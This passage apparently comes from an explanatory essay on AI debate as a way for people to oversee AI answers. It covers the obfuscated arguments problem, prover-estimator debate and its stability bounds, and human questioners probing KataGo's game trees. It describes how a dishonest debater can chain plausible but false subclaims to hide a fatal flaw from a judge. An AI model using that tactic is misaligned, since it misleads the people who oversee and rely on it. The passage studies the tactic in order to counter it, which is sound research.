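Equal skill doesn't help if the flaw is too hard for either side to find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim and repeats this until the false assumptions are enough to support a false answer.

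Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its prime factors is far harder. A dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. In the physics debates, honest arguments were also long and complicated, so the judge couldn't use their form to pick out the dishonest ones.

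*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters can't write everything out because the version of an argument that a person can check may be impossibly long, even when the AI's own calculation is short. Checking steps at random works only if the argument is small or contains many flaws. In an argument of 1,000 steps, 50 random checks find a single flaw 5% of the time, but if there are 100 flaws, they find at least one more than 99% of the time.

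The board game Hex has the same difficulty. A short proof shows that the first player can always win, but it doesn't give the moves, and on large boards nobody knows them. The claim "The second player wins from the empty board" is therefore false, but a strong defender might still beat every challenger who tries to disprove it by playing.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the challenger no longer has to locate the flaw:

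1. The *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what is left. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

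Suppose an argument depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. A challenger who had to name the false one would be right one time in ten. An estimator can instead say that exactly one is false, which gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. If the prover picks a subclaim that a person can judge and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

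The paper proves that an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability $\rho$ if its conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance. A smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. If two thirds of a set of studies found that a drug works, the claim that most of them found this has a $\rho$ of 4. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. The definition of stability in the paper's first version led to an error in the main theorem, which three later co-authors found and corrected. The paper reports no experiments.

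Game trees fit these conditions badly. The claim "A is safe against all 35 replies" fails if a single reply refutes it, so its $\rho$ is 35. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. At depth 3 that is about one part in 1.5 million, which is too small to be much use in training. The method suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive.

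### Letting the questioner open the branch

The person asking the question can also act as the challenger, which removes the need for a second AI system. Baier and Kaisers' tool already lets users name a move the program barely searched and have it searched further. People make different mistakes from a network, so a Go player may see that a ring of stones is in danger when KataGo rates it as safe.

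But the questioner has to suspect the right reply. In the earlier six-half-move calculation, there are 42,875 possible sequences of three replies. Someone who can narrow each reply to five plausible moves still has 125 sequences to consider. Irving and colleagues expect questioners trained as opponents to have an advantage over human questioners when there are so many possible questions that people can't think of the revealing ones.

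The questioner also has to choose the later replies. If a Go player opens the branch that attacks the ring and then asks KataGo to evaluate it, the evaluation may again show KataGo winning by a wide margin. The player has to continue the line until the stones come off the board. A weak player's failure to do this gives little reason to trust the program, for the same reason that a line against a weak challenger left the reader's doubt at 47%.

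*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges did worse when questioning a single adviser than with a debate, when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the evidence. Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit from letting the judge ask questions in preliminary runs. A questioner with a game tree is better placed than these judges, because they can play any legal reply and the program can't steer them away from it.

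A tool could help by listing the replies it searched least, with checks and captures first. A novice would then not have to think of the sacrifice unaided, but would still have to work out how to follow it up.
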